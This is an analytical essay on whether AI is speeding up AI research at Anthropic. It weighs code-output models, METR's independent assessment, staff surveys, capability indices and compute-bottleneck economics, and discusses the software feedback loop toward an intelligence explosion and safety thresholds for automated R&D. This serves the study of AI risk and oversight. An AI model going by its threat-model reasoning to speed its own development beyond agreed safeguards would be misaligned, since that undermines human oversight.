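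Kwa replies that the timing of the rise limits how much of it can be padding. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the baseline over the next two quarters. Newer models do not seem much wordier than earlier ones, so the later growth should be mostly real. Even if the entire first rise to 2.5 were padding, the remaining 3.2-fold growth would still give a speedup of 1.8 in the Cobb-Douglas version. The argument is fair, but Kwa has only anecdotes about how wordy the newer models are, and concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

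A harder problem is code that works well but that nobody much needed. METR (2026) shows how this distorts measurement with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests in an eight-hour day. Each document takes an hour. A pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The engineer values a balance of the two (formally, the square root of one times the other) and gives four hours to each, with or without AI. There are then three ways to work out the gain:

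- The old day's work, four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, now takes 4.8 hours instead of eight. By this measure the engineer is 1.67 times as fast.
- The new day's work, four documents and four pull requests, would have taken 24 hours by hand, which makes the engineer 3 times as fast.
- The value of a day's work has risen by a factor of 2.24.

The gain in value always lies between the other two measures if people divide their time well. When staff say how much longer their current work would take without AI, they are giving the second measure, the highest of the three. It can be extremely high if AI lets some tasks take almost no time. METR calls a task that somebody does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check.

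In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff said that 27% of the tasks Claude helped with would not have been done otherwise, according to Kawasaki, writing for the Japanese site @IT. Some of this extra work is very useful to customers but is not research and does not bring the next model any closer. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's online service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

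Kwa's model already allows for some of this, because it assigns less and less value to extra code. Kwa also argues that the code cannot be worthless if people choose to spend time on it. Most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25 times on such tasks, so code of this kind that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour's worth of core code. That minimum is so low that it rules out hardly any of the discounts a sceptic might apply.

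### The disagreement inside METR

Kwa prints one detailed objection from a colleague, Nate Rush, who finds a researcher speedup of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush gives more weight to Kwa's own caveats. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5 times and, as Rush puts it, "the argument falls apart". In the Cobb-Douglas version, 2.5 times the code gives a researcher speedup of 1.6x. Rush also worries more than Kwa about whose code Anthropic is counting. If much of the rise comes from people who build products for customers, researchers may have gained less than the average suggests.

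Kwa and Rush differ mainly in their judgement, as neither has data on how much of the code is useful. Rush's discounts seem at least as reasonable as Kwa's, and two modest discounts together are enough to bring the result well below 2.

Both versions of the model also assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. People may instead write code because it has become fun. They may also be wrong about where AI helps, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial were, although Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff know the tools too well to make quite that mistake. Kwa relies on this assumption when using the eightfold figure to rule out values of *σ* below 0.5, which would require coding speedups above 23 times. Without it, someone who believes that code is of little use without more thinking can accept the same figure and conclude that Anthropic's researchers are writing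 too much code.

### Help with the rest of the job

Kwa's model assumes that AI raises productivity only in coding, which makes the estimate too low, if anything. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

There is some evidence that models can help researchers decide what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments in which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models'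 suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models may be useful as a second opinion, but the test does not show that they have better judgement than the researchers.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development and collaborates on about 90% of it (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). If those figures are roughly right, an estimate based on coding alone leaves out a growing part of the gain. But Anthropic also says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, which may offset some of the time saved.

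Researchers' own estimates vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff using its best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called these answers very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

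A more careful survey produced lower numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly from outside the AI companies, how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who know best how wrong such guesses can be, gave lower answers on value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may well lean towards enthusiasts.

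Kwa's best guess, after all the caveats, is a speedup of about 2.5x. The survey and Rush's discounts both suggest a lower figure for the spring of 2026, perhaps 1.5x to 2x. Anthropic's researchers had better models than the people in the survey, so a speedup close to 2x, or somewhat more, seems more likely for them.

### From one researcher to a laboratory

A laboratory whose researchers all work 2.83 times as fast does not advance 2.83 times as fast, because its experiments also need compute. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a second Cobb-Douglas function for this step:

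$$R = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

*R* is the speed of the laboratory's research, *L* is the researcher speedup, and *C* is the growth in compute for experiments. An *L* of 4 means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Having four times as many employees would help much less.

With compute unchanged, a researcher speedup of 2.83 gives an overall research speedup of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. To double the pace of research, a laboratory would need a researcher speedup of about 3.5. Greenblatt's exponents are guesses, and an exponent on labour anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 also seems somewhat plausible to Greenblatt. The choice makes a big difference:

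| Exponent on labour | Overall research speedup if researchers are 2.83 times as fast | Researcher speedup needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10.1 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 |

The formula also assumes that faster researchers can partly make up for scarce compute, which some economists and AI researchers dispute.

Doubling the pace of research does not double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. With that split, an overall research speedup of 1.77 makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace of AI progress takes a researcher speedup of 5.3. Kwa uses the lower figure of 3.5 when discussing Anthropic's warning threshold, which is a doubling of "the overall pace of our AI progress" because of AI.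 If Greenblatt's split is right, 5.3 is the better figure to compare with that threshold.

Anthropic's estimate was far higher than either. When it released its assessment of Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, or 40x if that uplift was the 4x from the staff poll. Greenblatt found this hard to believe, and the formula would need an exponent on labour of only about 0.25 to produce it. A simpler explanation is that the 4x was not strictly a researcher speedup. Greenblatt's own guess for that month was about 1.55x, which gives an overall research speedup of 1.27.

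With *σ* at 1, the later figure of 45 times as much code implies a researcher speedup of 6.7, an overall research speedup of 2.8 and AI progress about 2.2 times as fast. In November METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Infobae reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. That range includes both 2.2 and the 1.5 implied by eightfold output, so we can't use it to determine which code figure better predicts the effect on research.

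## Is AI progress already faster because AI helps to make it?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it called its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff had used early versions of the model to find faults in its training, manage its deployment and interpret its test results. Using a model to help develop itself is the most literal form of the software loop. But OpenAI didn't say how much time this saved, so the loop may have sped up development very little.

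In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. That share is a poor guide to speed, because at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests and output had at most doubled. Anthropic's examples of Claude doing research are more informative.

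Anthropic repeats one test with each new model. Claude receives a program that trains a small neural network and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Faster training code lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. But Anthropic's engineers have presumably already removed the obvious inefficiencies from the programs that train its real models, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely.

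In another case, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored their methods by the share of a gap that they closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score reached} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of it in around a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They came up with their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

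The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to improve. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. The project is good evidence that agents can search for a solution without help once somebody has defined what counts as a solution.

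Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing what to work on. It answers the objection that this choice is the most important part of research by arguing that big new ideas arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that. For example, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. By trying one setting at a time, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging option that was causing the crashes. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

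That reply is plausible, but it is an argument about how research works, and examples can't show whether Anthropic's models as a whole are improving faster than before. Most of the company's other evidence came from asking its staff, a method METR had already criticized.

### METR's objection to the staff survey

In a February 2026 risk report on its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research and development, and cited a survey of staff who used them. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers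 to such questions.

METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the years before full automation, when AI could speed up research a great deal while people still did part of the work. This speedup could also be dangerous, and a survey about whether a model can take over research would not detect it.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the February evidence alone, but by May there was better evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. Much of the February evidence was also not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied substantially on internal research tests and its own monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders would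 need to see Anthropic's records to know whether it was speeding up.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR carried out its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, code volume, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on an agreed range of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over data.

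METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index called the AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original to solve a practical problem. No single benchmark is much use for comparing models that are years apart, because the early ones score close to zero on it and the late ones close to 100%. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

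$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here *α* sets how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with capability, and it has a separate value for each one. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then have comparable values of *C* even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

On this scale, each additional point of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Suppose a year of progress at the old pace tripled the odds on some benchmark. A model that scores 50% has odds of one to one, so a year later its successor would have odds of three to one and score 75%. At twice the old pace, the odds would rise ninefold and the successor would score 90%. Doubling the pace therefore doesn't double the gain in percentage points, which in this example rises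 from 25 to 40.

The index scores of Anthropic's best models rose almost linearly up to Opus 4.6, by about 13.6 points a year. METR estimates that since October 2025 they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's report as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025".

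METR also gives a wider range, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. The narrower interval accounts for the scatter of a small number of models around a line. It rests on the assumptions that the index measures the right thing and that the earlier period is a fair comparison, and METR has doubts about both.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the gain

A steeper line could simply mean that Anthropic began to enlarge its training runs more quickly, since larger runs make better models. Outsiders had suspected something like this of Mythos Preview, which belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus models.

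METR could check the compute figures, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still have contributed to steady progress. If a company quadruples its training compute every year, its models improve by about the same amount each year. For compute to accelerate that progress, its growth rate would have to rise.

With training compute ruled out, some other input must have grown. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. They thought a clear speedup would need a remarkable increase in something else. The use of AI for research had increased remarkably, and METR found that the interviews and surveys were consistent with this increase doubling the pace of progress. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers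 the number very uncertain.

If AI drives the speedup, its share of the speedup should have grown as people used it more, and the timing gives this some support. METR thinks that AI's share grew over the year and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Code output at Anthropic followed a similar path, with most of the rise in 2026.

Still, the 80% is a judgement, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. An argument by elimination also depends on having thought of every alternative. Anthropic could have hired better people, given them more compute for experiments or had a run of good ideas, any of which would speed up progress without larger training runs. METR could consider some of this because it had data on headcount and on which employees were behind which advances, but luck with ideas is much harder to measure.

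If 80% is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and would on its own have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research converts this back into a researcher speedup. Since Greenblatt attributes only two thirds of progress to better algorithms, algorithms would have to improve 2.1 times as fast, which would require researchers to be 3.8 times as productive. This is well above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring, but Anthropic had better models by October.

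It is also far below the 12-fold speedup that staff reported in October, which, as The Indian Express notes, was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In the same formula, a researcher speedup of 12 would make AI progress 2.9 times as fast, which is close to the top of METR's range, so the polls do not contradict METR's estimate outright. But the index suggests that the polls are too high by a factor of about three. METR gave them little weight, partly because one person's gain is different from the company's.

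### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed material, which they did. Readers can therefore argue about the index, but they largely have to take METR's word for the 80%.

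Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. McCandlish wrote that the details of what drives the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse. McCandlish accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

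The defence is partly reasonable, since a list of the methods that work best would be valuable to any competitor. It applies less clearly to, say, a summary of the staff surveys. But full publication might have settled little. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Members of METR's team disagreed with one another.

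METR takes donations. It accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. But Anthropic's estimates had been lower than METR's. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It later gave 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

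In an August risk report, Anthropic said that its models did not meet its threshold for extra safeguards, although Webull reports that the company was less confident of this than before. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of that report. It wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

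Kwa sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. By METR's central figures, it has not quite done so, because AI's part of the speedup is 1.7. But 1.9 is an average over a year in which the use of AI kept growing, and METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, so the pace in October could easily have been above the average. This uncertainty makes it hard to apply a rule that takes effect at exactly two.

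### Is the doubling real?

The sceptics had a good case as long as they could see only released models. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line, or about five months ahead of it, but Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above. That looks like a single jump from one unusually large model, after which progress might return to normal. Anthropic replied that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and so was not evidence of how fast its best models were improving.

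The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. METR had scores for three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz argues that once these scores are included, the data no longer fit a single jump followed by a return to the old trend. The forecaster Peter Wildeford made the same point and added that AI companies use their models with vastly more compute than their customers do.

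Another concern is that Anthropic chooses the benchmarks in its own index and may train its models with them in mind. Benjamin Todd noted in the spring that outsiders thought Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's public index, while on Anthropic's version it looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both comparisons used the same scores from Anthropic. If so, the difference came from the analysis and is not evidence about whether the internal tests are too generous. METR saw sample tasks and marking guides for the internal tests, which makes crude inflation of scores less likely, but it could not rule out that models improve faster on tests of this type than on other work.

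METR raises that problem itself. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which are also the easiest to train a model on because a computer can mark thousands of attempts. Progress on vaguer work may be slower. But METR also writes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world abilities, so the index could overstate or understate progress.

METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow for reasons specific to the company. If it was 20% below normal, the new pace would be 1.5 times the normal one, not 1.9. This possibility matters more because METR studied only Anthropic, and a laboratory that is catching up with its rivals can improve faster than the field as a whole. The assessment can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up by as much.

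AI progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had become faster than a straight line from 2023 would predict. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of the three measures was METR's time horizon. Anthropic says this horizon now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, which is 1.75 times as fast. An acceleration nearly as large as the one METR found can apparently come from one good idea about training.

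METR's comparison partly accounts for this, because reasoning models arrived during its earlier period and so raised the old rate as well as the new one. Another idea like reasoning models could still explain some of the change since October 2025, which is consistent with METR's view that other causes were important late that year.

Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's own team had not expected its finding either, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. Most likely, Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has sped up noticeably, and AI is a large part of the reason. The doubling is a fair central guess, but the 80% is much less certain.

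### How imperfect models can still speed up research

Claude's weakness at choosing what to work on is compatible with METR's finding. METR estimated how quickly the models are improving, and a model can improve at twice the old pace and still be worse than a trained employee.

A model also doesn't have to match that employee to save time. Suppose an analysis takes a researcher ten hours. With AI, the researcher spends one hour explaining the task and four hours correcting a draft that was not good enough to use. The work still takes half as long. If the corrections took nine hours, AI would save no time, and METR's 2025 trial showed that experienced people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and that little of the work is fully autonomous so far.

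People seem to be spending less time on corrections. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer should look like, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so these figures may be too high.

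## Would a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

Most of the speedup so far has come from AI helping with work that researchers used to do themselves. But experiments still occupy chips for hours or weeks no matter how quickly the code was written, and writing code faster does not increase the number of chips. Sceptics therefore expect the software loop to run short of compute even if AI takes over everything else.

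Experiments seem to use most of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. In March 2024, the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about what would hold back a fully automated laboratory. Most of them named the time that experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog (*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, 2025).

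### More researchers, the same chips

In economic terms, the objection is about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Researchers can replace some compute with labour by thinking harder about which experiments to run, stopping hopeless ones early or trying ideas on smaller networks. The objection is stronger if these methods soon stop saving more compute.

If both inputs have equal weight, the speed of research *R* is

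$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *L* is research labour, *C* is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. The exponents differ from those in Kwa's formula because a researcher can move hours from coding to thinking, but nobody can turn a spare researcher into a chip. With compute fixed at 1, the formula gives these speeds:

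| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, and adding more labour can never make it more than twice as fast. The same tenfold increase makes research 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, and 4.3 times as fast at 2. These differences are modest if AI multiplies labour by ten, but very large if it multiplies labour by a thousand. So people who disagree completely about where automation leads can still have similar expectations for the next year or two.

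Laboratories also keep adding chips, which raises every figure in the table, so progress would continue even with an elasticity below 1. Beyond some point, though, extra AI labour would hardly help, and research would speed up only about as fast as compute grows. Long training runs also limit experiments, even in a laboratory with plenty of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limited compute and long training runs among the things that could slow software progress. It describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but suggests that, on balance, the feedback loop could overcome such obstacles.

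### Opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' spending. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants the most research for its budget will use more compute per employee. The elasticity is roughly the percentage increase in compute per employee divided by ten. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations.

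In the basic version of the model, the two inputs are labour and compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58. This would make them very good substitutes, so a shortage of compute would hardly matter.

In the other version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, because results from small networks may not carry over. Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

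The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to wages. Measured by the price of such experiments, companies were spending a growing share on an input that was becoming more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

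Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, but they point out that if the basic version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result. They also list serious problems with the data. One seems bad enough to make the low estimate nearly worthless. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments per company constant. It also means that compute per employee is just training compute divided by three times the number of staff. Once the calculation controls for training compute, little variation is left for prices to explain, and the method would give an elasticity near zero even if the staff numbers were random.

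The high estimate, 2.58, has a different weakness. Companies were scaling up their training runs for many reasons during the years when chips were getting cheaper. If they would have bought most of that compute even without the price drop, the estimate is too high. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its compute on experiments is also well above the assumed one third, although the two sources may define research differently.

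### The argument from factories

Nobody has a good direct estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so people have borrowed one from other industries. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) quotes Epoch AI, which acknowledged this gap but noted that labour and capital are often poor substitutes elsewhere. Its example was American manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of 0.7. Epoch thought this was low enough for a loop driven by software alone to die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

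Davidson calls limited compute the best objection to a software-driven explosion, and calculates that if the borrowed figure is about 0.7, research on today's chips could never go more than five or six times as fast. The full range of economists' estimates Davidson had heard of gives limits from about 2 to 100 times.

Davidson then argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. In the manufacturing data, the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI might multiply research labour by thousands. The data also reflect changes in the number of workers, while AI could supply workers who are cleverer or think faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. Estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher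 over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, which fast AI workers might do in weeks.

Davidson also replies that compute matters only because researchers need it to run experiments. When better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a network of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such networks. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and better algorithms don't reduce the compute those need. But Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run fell considerably over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have steadily slowed over that period.

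This is a good reply, though the laboratories were also hiring quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold each year. The new staff may have made up for the missing experiments, but that would mean labour was replacing large experiments, which the sceptic says it cannot do.

Davidson's case also relies on a judgement about the limit itself. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. Forethought's interviews don't support so much confidence. The five researchers had to imagine the staff replaced by 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. They guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast as normal. In the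 formula with equal weights, those guesses correspond to elasticities from 0.5 to about 0.93. They don't contradict Davidson outright, because the copies were no cleverer than the people they replaced, but the researchers ran experiments for a living and found a low limit quite believable.

Davidson adds that any value between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference until AI has multiplied labour many thousands of times. This slightly understates the difference, because at a thousand times the labour the formula already gives a speed of 10 at 0.83 and 32 at 1.

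### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Much of this dispute depends on whether testing a change on a small network can show what it would do to a large one. The researchers Forethought interviewed said they already test most ideas on a small scale, and that coding time is usually what limits those tests. Faster coding would let them run many more with little extra compute. If small experiments were always enough, compute would be a weak bottleneck.

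But some methods work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helps a model like GPT-3 or GPT-4 but might do nothing for the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested this method only on small models might have rejected it. Testing on the smallest model that still gives a clear answer helps, but researchers have to know what size that is.

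More recent work suggests that the problem is common. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. By that estimate, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. At those rates, after five years the small models would need about an eighth of the original compute and the largest about a hundredth. Tests on small models alone would have missed most of the gain.

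Small experiments are still useful. If an improvement grows steadily with size, researchers can test it at several small sizes and extrapolate. They would miss only the methods that have no effect below a certain size. The greater worry is that if algorithms improved so fast partly because training runs kept growing, past progress is too optimistic a guide to what a laboratory could do with a fixed set of chips.

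### Getting more out of the chips

AI can also write code that wastes less of the compute a laboratory already has, which helps a great deal when compute is the bottleneck. In the worst case in the table, with an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times the labour, research would go 3.3 times as fast instead of 1.8 times if better software doubled the useful work done by each chip.

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind that writes variations of a program, tests them and builds on the best. Whitfill and Wu report that its discoveries cut the time Google needs to train a language model by 1%. That saving is worthwhile on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would do little to relieve a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate it grows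 by 1% every three days.

Claude achieved a far larger speedup, 52-fold, on Anthropic's small training program. Anthropic warns in a footnote that this result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. The company considers the test useful mainly for comparing models with one another and with people.

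Production code leaves much less room for improvement because engineers have already tuned it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a low-level routine runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, its speed can at most double. Each routine is also only part of a training run. If a routine takes up 5% of the running time, making it 1.25 times as fast saves 1% of the total, about what AlphaEvolve saved. Making it 52 times as fast would save less than 5%.

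Speeding up the programs that researchers write for their own experiments may save more compute. An engineer will spend a month speeding up a program that runs on thousands of chips, but not one that runs for an afternoon. If an agent can do the work in a few minutes, it becomes worthwhile for the shorter program too. Since experiments seem to use most of a laboratory's compute, a modest saving on each could add up to more than AlphaEvolve's 1%. No laboratory appears to have published a figure for this total saving.

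The interviewed researchers disagreed about the other ways to save compute. They said that large experiments lose little compute to coding errors, because people find most of these in small trial runs first, but that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, has more coding errors, so fixing them would save more. One researcher thought that a lot of compute goes to experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question, and that avoiding those would help considerably. One view was that better scheduling would save little, at least in large experiments, because companies already use their chips carefully. Another researcher expected large gains from better coordination, because teams in big companies sometimes work on things of doubtful value.

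### Choosing better experiments

If the waste lies mainly in badly chosen experiments, judgement matters more than code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments compared with human experts. It set eight research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model, and allowed 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. The model or person being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same Claude model wrote and ran everyone's code, so differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

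Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The error range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

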